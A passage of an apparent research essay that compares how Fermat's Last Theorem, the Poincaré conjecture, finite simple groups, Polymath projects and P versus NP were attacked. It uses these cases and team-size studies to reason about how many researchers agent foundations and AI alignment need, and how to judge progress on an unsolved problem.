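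Katz then refereed part of the manuscript, and by September his questions had led Wiles to a step that failed. The proof needed an upper limit on the size of a certain group, and Wiles had wrongly claimed that a recent method of Victor Kolyvagin and Matthias Flach supplied it. Other mathematicians pressed him to release the manuscript so that they could look for a repair. He kept it back and tried alone, then brought in his former student Richard Taylor. In September 1994, Wiles was close to giving up. While trying to understand why the method failed, he realised that the reason also showed how to rescue an approach he had abandoned three years earlier. According to Ribet, Wiles had noticed early in his work that the limit would follow if certain algebraic systems had an especially simple structure. Taylor and Wiles proved that they do. The two papers, 129 pages in all, filled the May 1995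 issue of the *Annals of Mathematics*.

Nobody can say whether a larger group would have closed the gap sooner. Even before the repair, it was clear that much of the work would last. In August 1994, with Fermat's claim still unproved, Ribet lectured on the methods because they had already produced the first infinite collection of genuinely different modular curves. Rubin and Silverberg separated the theorems that depended on the doubtful calculation from those that did not.

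### Waiting, working and building tools

The proof appeared 358 years after Fermat's note, but for most of that time few able mathematicians were working on it. Carl Friedrich Gauss, the leading mathematician of his day, wrote in 1816 that the theorem interested him very little as an isolated claim, since he could easily invent many others that nobody could prove or refute. The number of people working on it rose sharply after 1908, when the industrialist Paul Wolfskehl's bequest of 100,000 marks for a proof became public. Amateurs sent in 621 attempts in the first year, all of them wrong. Measuring effort by headcount would wrongly rank that year among the most productive in the problem's history.

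Serious work on the approach that succeeded took much less time. Wiles spent eight years on it, including the repair, and Taylor spent less than one. Including the work of Frey, Serre and Ribet makes the total about ten years. Counting from Taniyama's problems makes it forty, but for most of those years people collected evidence for the conjecture and worked out its consequences without seriously trying to prove it.

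Far more people built the tools than used them. Starting in the 1950s, Kenkichi Iwasawa developed a theory out of Kummer's work, which Wiles had used since his doctorate. Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell proved a theorem around 1980 that gave Wiles's argument its starting point. Barry Mazur worked out in the 1980s how to study whole families of the objects that Wiles needed to compare. Ribet's short survey of the background lists over ninety works. Some are textbooks or articles for general readers, but the research papers rest on many others that he does not list. A few hundred contributors seems a fair guess.

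A 1975 count of the people working on Fermat's Last Theorem would have left out Shimura, Langlands and Mazur, whose work the eventual proof used. A count of a few dozen people in agent foundations may be too low for the same reason, since an economist or a learning theorist could be developing the tool the field will need. But adding everyone in neighbouring subjects would make the count too high, because most of their work will turn out not to matter, and we won't know which parts do until the problem is solved.

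Frey's curve also changed who could usefully work on the problem. Specialists in elliptic curves had no professional reason to think about Fermat until the curve tied his theorem to a central conjecture in their own subject. Agent foundations has no such link so far. If someone proved that a conjecture many mathematicians already care about would settle one of its questions, more people could work on that question without joining the field.

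### Other ways to organise the work

Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture resembles Wiles's. In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked whether a three-dimensional space must be a sphere, up to stretching and bending, if it is finite, has no edge, and every loop in it can shrink to a point. In 1982 Richard Hamilton introduced a process that smooths out a curved space, much as heat spreads through metal until the temperature is even. He planned to let the process run and see what shape remained, but the space could pinch or tear on the way. Perelman worked on this problem alone for about seven years and posted the solution online in 2002 and 2003. Three teams then took about three years to check it and write out the details. When Perelman refused a million-dollar prize in 2010, he said Hamilton's contribution had been as great as his own.

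The classification of finite simple groups took about a hundred authors. A group is an exact description of a set of symmetries, such as the rotations of a cube. Simple groups make up all other finite groups, roughly as primes make up whole numbers. The theorem sorts the finite simple groups into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. Most of the proof appeared between the 1950s and the 1980s, in several hundred articles totaling more than 10,000 pages. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step plan, which let specialists work on separate cases at the same time. He declared the proof complete in the early 1980s, but one case relied on an unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled that case in 2004 with about 1,200 more pages.

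The Polymath projects tried to include anyone who wanted to help. In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, asked on his blog whether a large number of people could solve a problem together by posting short comments. He chose a theorem about patterns in long strings of symbols. It already had a difficult proof, and he asked for a simpler one. After 37 days, 27 people had written about 800 mathematical comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded.

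| Problem | Who finished it | Time on the final attempt | Source of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Wiles, with Taylor for the repair | 8 years | Frey, Serre and Ribet |
| Poincaré conjecture | Perelman | about 7 years | Hamilton |
| Finite simple groups | about 100 authors | about 50 years | the authors themselves, especially Gorenstein |
| First Polymath project | 27 commenters | 37 days | Gowers, who adapted known methods |

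Having many people helped when someone had already divided the problem into parts, as Gorenstein did for finite simple groups, or when they had a promising method to start from, as the Polymath participants did. A later Polymath project, begun in 2010 on a question of Paul Erdős about sequences of +1 and −1, had no such method. Its participants reduced the question to a simpler one and then stalled. In 2015 Terence Tao, who had taken part, solved Erdős's question by combining their reduction with ideas from new work by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł. More commenters in 2010 would probably not have helped much, since those ideas did not yet exist.

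A large group can also help after a breakthrough. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. A Polymath project lowered that bound to 4,680 within months. James Maynard, who had just finished his doctorate, then reached 600 with a different method, and the project used his ideas to reach 246. The project improved the bound quickly, but the main ideas came from Zhang and Maynard, who each worked alone. Terence Tao had also found Maynard's method independently.

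### Studies of team size

It is easy to pick individual stories like these to suit an argument, so it helps to look at large samples too. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi, 2007) covers 19.9 million papers from five decades and 2.1 million patents. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5. In mathematics it rose only from 1.22 to 1.84, but the share of papers with more than one author tripled, from 19% to 57%.

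In 1955, team papers in science and engineering received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers, and by 2000 the ratio was 2.1. Teams have more members to cite their own work, but the advantage remained after the researchers removed self-citations. This doesn't prove that working in a team makes a paper better, because able people may attract more collaborators.

Citations show how much attention a paper received, but not whether it opened a new direction. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, tried to measure this for more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They looked at the later works that cite a given paper, the earlier works it drew on, or both. Let i be the number that cite only the paper, j the number that cite both the paper and its sources, and k the number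 that cite only its sources. The paper's disruption is

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k).

A paper's disruption score is close to 1 if later researchers cite it without citing its sources, and close to −1 if they always cite them together. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Teams of ten were more likely to write a highly cited paper, usually by developing ideas that were already prominent.

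That result suits a field looking for new definitions, but the measure is crude. A long reference list gives later authors more chances to cite one of a paper's sources, which lowers D even if the paper is highly original. Turing's 1936 paper might also have a low D in its early years, because people who cited it often cited Church too.

Newer figures confirm that mathematicians collaborate more than they used to. *Some Patterns of Research in Mathematics* (Agustín-Aquino, 2026) compared 401 author profiles from MathSciNet, the main database of mathematical publications, with a full survey from 2005. The share of authors with only one paper had fallen from 43% to 32.42%. A sample of this size could be off by about five percentage points by chance, so a fall of more than ten is probably real if the sample is representative. The median number of coauthorship links between a mathematician and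 Erdős, who wrote with hundreds of people, had fallen from 5 to 4, so mathematicians as a whole have become more closely linked by coauthorship. Earlier, *Evolutionary Events in a Mathematical Sciences Research Collaboration Network* (2012) had found that the shift towards collaboration was stronger in applied than in pure mathematics. Pure mathematicians had fewer collaborators but published more per person.

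Average team size can mislead because a few enormous teams can pull it up, as *A quantitative perspective on ethics in large team science* (2014) warns. It is also hard to tell from an author list who did what, because mathematicians usually list names alphabetically, according to *The Effect of Gender in the Publication Patterns in Mathematics* (2016). The more serious problem for a forecaster is that these studies count the names on a paper, not the people whose work it needed. They would count Wiles's main paper as the work of one person. *Team size matters* (2014) describes the lone genius as one of science's "keystone myths" and notes that even Einstein co-wrote several papers. Wiles did work alone for seven years, but his proof needed the work of hundreds of predecessors.

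### Why doubling the researchers need not double the pace

Some parts of a problem have to wait for others. Ribet could not have proved his theorem about Frey's curve before somebody thought of the curve. Suppose that a problem contains s years of work that people must do in order, and w years that they can divide among themselves. Then n researchers need

T = s + w/n

years. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the same argument in 1967 about machines with several processors.

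Suppose a problem requires 20 years of work that must be done in sequence and 80 years of work that can be divided among researchers. Four researchers would need 20 + 80/4 = 40 years, and eight would need 20 + 80/8 = 30, so doubling the team raises the pace by only a third. Forty researchers would need 22 years, and no team could finish in less than 20.

The formula is too generous in some ways. It assumes that everyone is equally able and that nobody repeats anyone else's work. It also leaves out the time people spend explaining their work to each other, and doubling a team from four people to eight raises the number of pairs from 6 to 28. Newcomers may also choose different problems, as Pace thought most newcomers to alignment had done. Economists have found falling returns in practice. Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip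 every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, though partly because the remaining improvements were harder.

In other ways the formula understates how much adding people can help. When nobody knows which approach will work, more people can try more approaches at once. If each approach has a small, independent chance of success, doubling the number of approaches nearly doubles the chance that at least one succeeds. New people may also bring an idea that shortens the part that has to be done in order, as Frey did for Fermat's Last Theorem.

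For a definition problem, the part of the work that must be done in order is probably large at first, because researchers can't divide up the lemmas of a theory whose central notion is still vague. Church, Turing and Post each worked out a complete definition of computability. Having three people on the problem hardly shortened the wait for a first answer, but it gave everyone more reason to trust that answer. New researchers in agent foundations might help in the same way, as long as they don't all start from MIRI's ideas.

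### Geniuses, or a hundred researchers

In the 2025 exchange under *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, the participant who thought humanity had hardly tried to solve alignment also wrote that substantial progress on deep technical problems typically comes from geniuses of a kind that appears only a few times in a generation, from large groups of researchers, or usually from both. Another commenter calls him only David, and he is apparently David Manheim, co-author of the 2022 survey of arguments about agent foundations. He counted at most half a dozen such geniuses alive today, each of whom had created or greatly advanced a whole field, and named Tao and the geometer William Thurston as examples. By a large group he meant a hundred or more top people. He thought that even this would not guarantee progress.

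Several cases fit Manheim's claim. The classification of finite simple groups had a hundred authors, including some of the best mathematicians of their time. The first Polymath project had only 27 contributors, but they included Tao and Gowers, both winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Kolmogorov and Gödel would meet almost anyone's standard for a great mind. The history of cybernetics does not count against the claim, since Manheim never said that great minds are enough.

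Zhang is the clearest exception to the claim that geniuses solve all the deep problems. He was in his late fifties, had published very little, and worked alone on a problem that most specialists had put aside. Wiles is harder to place, because his colleagues respected him highly in 1986 but few would have put him among the half-dozen greatest minds alive. Turing was an unknown 23-year-old when he solved the decision problem, and we now call him a genius largely because of that paper and his later work. If solving a deep problem makes someone a genius, the claim is true by definition and can't help us predict anything about a field. A fair test would count only the people experts would have named before the result, and they would not have named Zhang or Turing.

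Manheim's claim fits Zhang and Wiles if we also count the people who built their tools, since Zhang relied on decades of work on prime numbers and Wiles on hundreds of number theorists. But by that count, nearly every modern proof has a large group behind it, even proofs of modest results. Manheim said "typically", so a few exceptions do not refute him, but they do make the current number of agent foundations researchers weaker evidence about the field's prospects. A stronger reason to doubt those prospects is that Zhang and Wiles inherited well-tested tools, while agent foundations researchers have to make many of their own.

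The second claim came in reply, apparently from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who co-wrote the logical induction paper. He first objected that some agent foundations researchers were plainly geniuses by any reasonable standard. After Manheim explained his higher bar, Benson-Tilsen suggested that the problem might need many hundreds of people who meet it, though he said the number was made up. He argued that a deep and comprehensive understanding of minds would be much harder than anything people have achieved so far, and that perhaps no group of people alive today could reach it.

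If six people who meet Manheim's standard are alive at any time and each works for forty years, it would take 2,000 years for 300 of them to complete their careers. None of the cases here needed anywhere near 300 such people. The classification of finite simple groups comes closest, but most of its hundred authors were excellent specialists who did not meet that standard. The largest collaborations in physics have thousands of authors, mainly because it takes so many people to build and run the machines.

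These cases cannot refute Benson-Tilsen, because he rejects the comparison with past problems. He bases this on the difficulty of the subject and, apparently, his own experience. In another comment he described himself as very smart but unable to get properly started on the problem, and said that more able colleagues had failed too. He concluded that there is probably a threshold of ability below which people make no real progress. If so, the formula above is irrelevant for most recruits, because adding people below the threshold would add nothing. But able people also fail to get started when a single idea is missing. Hilbert's circle included some of the best mathematicians in the world, and in the 1920s none of them knew how to prove that a procedure does not exist.

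A complicated subject can also have a simple theory. Turing's definition of computability takes only a few pages, because he left out everything about human calculators that did not matter. If agent foundations needs a definition of that sort, a small group could find it. Benson-Tilsen was thinking of a full understanding of how minds work, which is a much larger goal. If AI safety requires that, the success of small teams in computability and probability gives little reason for optimism.

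## Judging progress on an unsolved problem: P versus NP

Turing, Kolmogorov and Wiles solved their problems, so we can count the years each problem took. A fair comparison for agent foundations also needs problems that are still open, because a list of solved problems leaves out the slowest ones. For an open problem we know only its present age, and we need other evidence to judge whether anyone is getting closer. The evidence on P versus NP is unusually good because researchers have proved theorems about why their own methods fail, and one of them has polled the others since 2002 on when they expect a solution.

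### Checking a guest list and finding one

Suppose a host has to decide which of three people to invite. At least one of Ann, Ben and Cara must come. Ann refuses to come with Ben, and also refuses to come with Cara. Ben will come only if Cara does, and Cara only if Ann does. If A means "Ann comes", and so on, the host needs to make this formula true:

(A or B or C) and (not A or not B) and (not A or not C) and (not B or C) and (not C or A)

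If someone suggests inviting Ann alone, the host can check one by one that all five conditions hold. Finding that answer takes longer, because the obvious method is to try all eight possible guest lists, and only this one works. With 100 possible guests and a few hundred conditions, a computer can still check a list in an instant, but trying all 2¹⁰⁰ lists at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Better methods exist, but nobody knows whether any of them is quick for every set of conditions. Computer scientists call this problem satisfiability, or SAT.

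P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program always solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate, such as a guest list, that a program can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a program that can solve the problem needs no certificate. The open question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

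A "no" answer need not have a short certificate. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the example of Keld Helsgaun, who in March 2003 found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Anyone with the data could check the length of his route, but researchers needed another fourteen months and the equivalent of 85 years of processing on a single computer to show that no shorter route existed.

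### From Gödel's letter to Karp's list

In 1956 Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about a limited version of Hilbert's decision problem. Church and Turing had shown that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary formula has a proof. Gödel asked how long a machine would need to determine whether a formula has a proof of length n. If it needed only about n or n² steps, he wrote, machines could take over mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. A machine can check a proof quickly, so the problem is in NP. Gödel's letter came to light only in the 1980s.

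Stephen Cook stated the question publicly in 1971 and showed that SAT is as hard as any problem in NP. His argument starts with any problem in NP and a program that checks its certificates. A complete record of one run of the program can be written as a table, with a row for every step and a column for every memory cell. Cook gave each possible entry a true-or-false variable. He then wrote a formula requiring each row to follow from the one above by the program's rules, and the last row to show that the program accepted the certificate. Some choice of values makes the formula true exactly when the program would accept some certificate. The program runs in polynomial time, so the formula has polynomial length. A quick method for SAT would therefore give a quick method for every problem in NP.

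Problems in NP with this property are called NP-complete. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 well-known problems, in areas such as scheduling and packing, are NP-complete too. Leonid Levin had found similar results independently in Moscow and published them in 1973. A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would yield one for all of them.

Lipton and Regan (2020), in *Our Thoughts on P=NP*, give two possible starting dates, 1956 and 1971, so the problem is now 70 or 55 years old. The later date is better for comparison with MIRI's 2014 agenda or Hilbert's list, because the 1956 date refers to a private letter that hardly anyone could have responded to.

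### Three barriers

Most researchers believe that P and NP differ. Three theorems explain why whole families of attempts to prove it cannot succeed.

In 1939 Turing introduced the oracle, an unspecified source of answers. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found that if every program may consult the same oracle, the answer to P versus NP depends on which oracle it is.

One of their oracles makes P equal to NP by answering any question that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computer took. A computer can look for a guest list by trying every list in turn and reusing the same memory, so the oracle can answer at once whether a suitable list exists. The same goes for every other problem in NP. This holds even if the checking program also consults the oracle, because a computer with that much memory can work out the oracle's answers itself.

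Another of their oracles makes P and NP different. It holds a collection of strings of 0s and 1s, and a program can use it only to check whether a particular string is in the collection. The problem is to determine whether the collection contains any string of length n. A program can verify a "yes" by checking the right string, but to find that string it may have to check all 2ⁿ. Baker, Gill and Solovay chose the collection to defeat every polynomial-time program in turn. For each program, they picked a length n greater than that of any string earlier programs had checked, and large enough that this program has no time to check every string of length n. The oracle returns "no" for each string of that length that the program checks. If the program then answers that the collection has no string of length n, they add one that it did not check. If it answers that there is one, they add none.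 Every polynomial-time program is therefore wrong at some length.

The halting argument works equally well with an oracle, because it only runs a program and does the opposite of what that program predicts. Complexity theorists say that such a proof relativizes. A relativizing proof that P and NP differ would also apply with the first oracle, where they are equal, and a relativizing proof that they are equal would also apply with the second, where they differ. Baker, Gill and Solovay's theorem therefore rules out any proof, in either direction, that only runs programs without examining how they work.

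Many researchers then turned to circuits, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates. If circuits for SAT must grow faster than any polynomial in the input size, P and NP differ. In the 1980s researchers proved that circuits with a fixed number of layers need enormous numbers of gates just to determine whether the input contains an odd number of 1s. To prove this, they set most of the inputs to random values. A small shallow circuit almost always becomes trivial when this is done, but the correct answer still depends on every remaining input.

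In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that nearly all such proofs rely on a property of functions that meets three conditions:

- No function with small circuits has the property.
- A reasonable share of all functions have it.
- A program can test for it in time polynomial in the size of the function's complete table of values.

Razborov and Rudich called a proof that a problem needs large circuits natural if it relies on an efficient test that random functions often pass and functions with small circuits always fail. Cryptographers build pseudorandom functions that have small circuits but are meant to look random to every efficient test. A natural proof that SAT needs large circuits would therefore break the strongest of these functions. If they are as secure as most cryptographers believe, which requires some problems to be very hard, no such proof exists.

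The natural proofs barrier depends on an unproved assumption, unlike the theorem about oracles. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas, wrote in November 2026 that he was "virtually certain" AI companies had important unpublished results in cryptography (reported in Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*). If one of those results broke pseudorandom functions in general, the barrier would disappear. But this is a rumour, and breaking one widely used cipher would not be enough to remove the barrier.

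Around 1990 researchers found proofs that do not relativize. They turned logical formulas into polynomials by replacing "x and y" with xy and "not x" with 1 − x. The polynomial agrees with the formula when the variables are 0 or 1, but we can also evaluate it at other numbers, so we can learn more about the formula than we would by running a program without looking inside it. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended the oracle barrier to these methods, and called the new barrier algebrization. They let programs consult both an oracle and a polynomial that extends its answers to other numbers. The main results proved with the new methods still held, but P equals NP for some of these extended oracles and not for others. A proof that uses only the polynomial method and the simulation of programs therefore cannot settle P versus NP.

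None of the three theorems shows that the problem is insoluble, and some methods avoid one barrier but not another. A diagonal argument, for example, avoids the natural proofs barrier because it concerns one specially constructed function, but on its own it relativizes. In 2010 Ryan Williams got past all three barriers by combining several techniques, but his result was modest. It shows that a class much larger than NP contains problems that circuits of a certain weak type and reasonable size cannot solve.

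### What the experts expected

William Gasarch of the University of Maryland has polled researchers on P versus NP three times. He reported the results in *The P=?NP Poll* (2002), *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74* (2012) and *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (2019).

| | 2002 | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 100 | 152 | 124 |
| Believe P and NP differ | 61% | 83% | 88% |
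| Expect a solution before 2100 | 62% | 53% | 66% |
| Expect it after 2100 | 17% | 41% | 34% |

The second row rises mostly because fewer people declined to answer, so it is weak evidence of growing confidence. In 2002, 22 people gave no opinion. Among those who chose "equal" or "different", the share for "different" was 87% in 2002, 91% in 2012 and 88% in 2019, with no clear trend.

The dates by which respondents expected a solution changed more. Optimism fell between 2002 and 2012, then rose above its 2002 level by 2019. The later rise amazed Gasarch because there had been little or no progress since 2012. He had switched to an online form, so more non-specialists may have answered. Of the people who had thought seriously about the problem, 55% expected a solution before 2100, compared with 69% of the others.

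Opinions about methods also changed. In 2002, by Gasarch's count, 36 of the 52 respondents who named a technique expected the solution to use a known one that no one yet knew how to apply. In 2012, only 5 of 77 thought known techniques would be enough. He sorted the answers differently each time, so the exact numbers mean little, but the drop is so large that respondents probably did lose confidence in existing techniques.

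The early predicted dates have passed without a solution. In 2002, 17 people expected one by the end of 2019. Paul Beame, a respondent in 2012, recalled a 1986 magazine article in which two prominent researchers had expected one by 2000. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (Lipton and Regan, 2019) reports a forecast, based on solved conjectures, that gave roughly even odds for 2024. Clyde Kruskal answered 2036 in the first poll and repeated it in the third, "so that I can be wrong only once". Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, wrote in 2019 that he would always say 50 years in the future. That is consistent if the chance of a solution each year never changes, because the expected wait then stays the same however long the problem has been open.

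In 2019 Gasarch also asked people who believed that P and NP differ to imagine hearing from three respected experts that the question had been settled, but not which way. Of 89 people, 72 still thought the two would turn out to differ. Gasarch would have switched to "equal", because a clever algorithm could be found suddenly, while a proof that none exists seemed very far away.

### Fortnow's judgment in June 2026

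Fortnow was much more pessimistic on 10 June 2026, after an AI system had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Fortnow, 2026), he wrote that researchers did not even have a viable approach. He did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine, separately or working together".

His main reason was that polynomial-time programs can work in strange ways. For example, a program that tests whether a network contains k people who all know each other need not search for such a group. It could calculate numbers called eigenvalues from the table of who knows whom, and answer "yes" if two of them with prime positions in the list are far enough apart. This method fails, but a proof that P and NP differ has to exclude it and infinitely many others. Fortnow wrote that we know no way to handle polynomial-time programs in general except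 to simulate them, and relativization shows that simulation is not enough. Work on circuits, on the length of proofs and on algebraic geometry had all stalled well short of solving the full problem.

He added that people could not prove even much weaker statements, such as that SAT has no quadratic-time algorithm. He also wrote that for every AI proof there were hundreds of problems on which AI had made no progress, and that Erdős's conjectures were far easier than the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems, which include P versus NP.

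An anonymous commenter raised the best objection. The proof that no program solves the halting problem also has to exclude infinitely many programs, including some that run for an astronomically long time, yet it is short. The need to exclude every program therefore cannot by itself make P versus NP hard. Someone replied that the halting proof excludes all programs, however long they run, while a proof that P ≠ NP has to exclude only the fast ones, which is much harder.

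The reply is right, but time limits alone do not rule out the diagonal argument. Since the 1960s mathematicians have used it to prove that some problems can be solved in about n³ steps but not in n². The diagonal program simulates each of the faster programs and gives the opposite answer, which takes somewhat more time than those programs have. To prove that P and NP differ this way, a program would have to give a different answer from every polynomial-time program, whatever the degree, while solving a problem whose answers a single polynomial-time program can check. Nobody knows how to construct one, and Baker, Gill and Solovay showed that simulation alone is not enough. So the objection refutes Fortnow's point about infinitely many algorithms but not his point about the lack of a method.

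The same commenter suggested that the shortest proof might combine ideas from three or four distant areas of mathematics, that no single person is an expert in all of them, and that an AI system could combine them. Jacob Steinhardt had made much the same point about scattered tools in 2013.

### Still open in December 2026

P versus NP was still on the Clay Institute's list of unsolved problems in early December 2026, as Eurasia Review noted. But by then AI systems had produced surprising results on closely related questions.

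In October OpenAI announced an algorithm for SAT that refutes the exponential time hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, the time needed to solve SAT with three terms in each condition grows exponentially with the number of variables. Most experts had believed it. Boaz Barak wrote in the 2012 poll that "SAT almost certainly requires exponential time to solve". The new algorithm is still far slower than polynomial time. On 4 November Fortnow wrote in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he had "given up predicting" what AI would prove next, though he still thought that P versus NP needed new techniques that AI would not find on its own.

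On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-generated proofs of what researchers often call the algebraic version of P ≠ NP. Leslie Valiant conjectured it in 1979. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. If the rows are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, too, the two formulas differ only in their plus and minus signs. A computer can calculate the determinant of an n × n table in a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent can't be calculated in a polynomial number. According to the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), in more than forty years nobody had proved that the permanent needs more than about n² log n operations, which is not much more than the n² it takes just to read the table.

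The new bounds grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ, which is roughly what the best known method needs. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that both proofs seem to compress a supposed small circuit and then apply a diagonal argument, which should let them avoid the natural proofs barrier. Aaronson did not yet know how they avoid an algebraic counterpart of relativization. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. But according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), no mathematician had yet checked Anthropic's argument in full, and Varun Kanade at Oxford thought that P versus NP itself still needs new methods.

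After the October result, Aaronson had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and he now raised it to 96%. The next day, he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) that OpenAI had also claimed to have proved that multiplying two large n × n tables of numbers takes at least about n^2.25 operations. He had never expected any bound above n² to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. He wrote in the post that he felt, for the first time, that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far".

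### Slow or stuck

A busy field may be slowly getting closer to its goal, or it may be stuck. Four kinds of evidence might help us tell which, and P versus NP shows how far we can trust each.

A researcher who knows the barriers can drop a hopeless idea in an afternoon instead of spending years on it, and also knows what a successful proof has to do differently. That puts the field in a better position than one that keeps failing without knowing why. Barrier results can still look like failure, and when Gasarch told his friends that his field had made progress on ruling out techniques, they laughed at him. The last of the three barriers dates from 2008, and nobody has since proved that P and NP differ.

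Solved special cases are more direct evidence of progress, as long as they get steadily closer to the full problem. Kummer's successors proved Fermat's Last Theorem for every exponent up to about 4 million, but the general proof used different methods. In circuit complexity, the special cases mostly stopped getting more general. One commenter on Fortnow's post found it maddening that in almost forty years nobody had proved strong limits for circuits only slightly more powerful than those covered by results from the 1980s.

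The number of theorems is easy to measure but is a weaker sign of progress. Thousands of papers in complexity theory prove statements of the form "if this conjecture is true, then that problem is hard". Gasarch and two colleagues had just published a book of more than 500 pages on such results. By November, Gasarch and Fortnow were joking that three of its chapters were obsolete, because AI systems had refuted the exponential time hypothesis and two similar conjectures. The theorems in those chapters are still correct, but they no longer show that any problem is hard. A young field can also prove many theorems from an assumption or a definition that later turns out to be wrong.

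Changes in expert opinion are useful if we know what caused them. The shift towards optimism between 2012 and 2019 followed no discovery, so we can learn very little from it. Aaronson's change of mind in November 2026 followed particular theorems that he could name. Even when experts firmly agree, they can be wrong. In 2012 Lane Hemaspaandra, who edited the column in which Gasarch's polls appeared, listed several questions on which most theorists had agreed but turned out to be wrong.

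In June 2026 all four kinds of evidence suggested that work on Valiant's conjecture was stuck. The best bound for the permanent had hardly improved in forty years. The best-known plan for proving the conjecture, Ketan Mulmuley's geometric complexity theory, had not produced a proof, and the AI systems did not use it. Number theorists had been similarly pessimistic about the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture in 1986, when Wiles began work on it. Evidence that a field is stuck shows the limits of its known methods. It is a good reason not to expect steady progress, but a much weaker reason to rule out a sudden solution, and we can't use it to predict when one might come.

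### Barriers for definitions

Most of the work in agent foundations is finding definitions, so a barrier there would have to be a theorem that no definition can meet certain requirements all at once, rather than a theorem about proof methods.

The search for a definition of computability had such a barrier. Much as the oracles rule out a family of proofs, the diagonal argument rules out every definition that includes only functions that have a value for every input and also lets a procedure list them all. The argument also shows that a definition must drop one of these two conditions. Turing's drops the first, because some of his machines never produce a value.

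A similar theorem about reasoning under logical uncertainty shows that no program can assign probabilities to all statements of arithmetic so that the probabilities obey the ordinary rules and the axioms get probability 1. Suppose a program could compute such probabilities to any desired accuracy. A second program could then go through the statements one at a time and accept either the statement or its negation, always choosing one that has a clearly positive probability together with everything accepted so far. One of the two always keeps at least half of the remaining probability, so the program would never get stuck or contradict the axioms. It would produce a consistent system that settles every question of arithmetic, which Rosser's strengthening of Gödel's theorem rules out. Logical induction avoids this barrier by allowing its estimates to break the rules at any given time, as long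 as they obey them in the limit.

A system that pursues a goal perfectly can behave exactly like one that pursues the opposite goal and always makes the worst possible choice. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferring the simplest explanation of the behaviour does not settle which goal the system has. So a definition of "goal" that uses only behaviour and simplicity will not work, and researchers have to add an assumption about how the system reasons or look at what happens inside it.

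Barriers to finding a definition are less final than those for P versus NP, because people can decide that one of the requirements was unnecessary. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can turn rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting a few conditions that all seem fair. Economists responded by arguing about which condition to give up, and some proposed having voters score the options instead of ranking them. A barrier would be strong evidence that the search for a definition is a dead end only if nobody was willing to give up any of the requirements.

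### P versus NP as a yardstick for alignment

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a graph of how hard it might be to align superintelligent AI. The marks on its scale include "trivial", the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, used the graph to explain his own view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He expects people to succeed if they only have to train away bad behaviour they can detect. But he thinks alignment could well be as hard as Apollo, and that we have little evidence against this. He is "somewhat skeptical" that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close.

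*How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) tries to calibrate a scale of difficulty whose marks include the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP. Historians can estimate how much work the first two took because people finished them. P versus NP is still unsolved, so the work done so far gives only a lower bound. If an AI system proved next year that P and NP differ, the mark would turn out to be much lower than most people had thought.

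The order of the marks also depends on what the scale measures. About 400,000 people worked on Apollo at its peak, while probably no more than a few thousand have worked seriously on P versus NP. P versus NP would rank well below Apollo by hours of work so far, and above it only if difficulty means the lack of a plan. By late 1962 NASA had chosen how to reach the Moon and could divide the work among contractors. Andy Klapper, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky, pointed out in Gasarch's first poll that nobody had a list of steps that would settle P versus NP, like the one Wiles had for Fermat's Last Theorem. Agent foundations has no such list either.

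## Estimating the yearly chance of a solution from many problems

P versus NP has been open for 55 years, but a forecaster can't tell from that alone how many more years it will take. A list of many problems is more useful. If some have been solved, and we know how long the others have been open, we can estimate a typical problem's chance of being solved in a given year. Researchers have done this with lists of mathematical conjectures, and two teams used the results to estimate the chance of a solution to P versus NP by 2024.

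### Counting the problems that are still open

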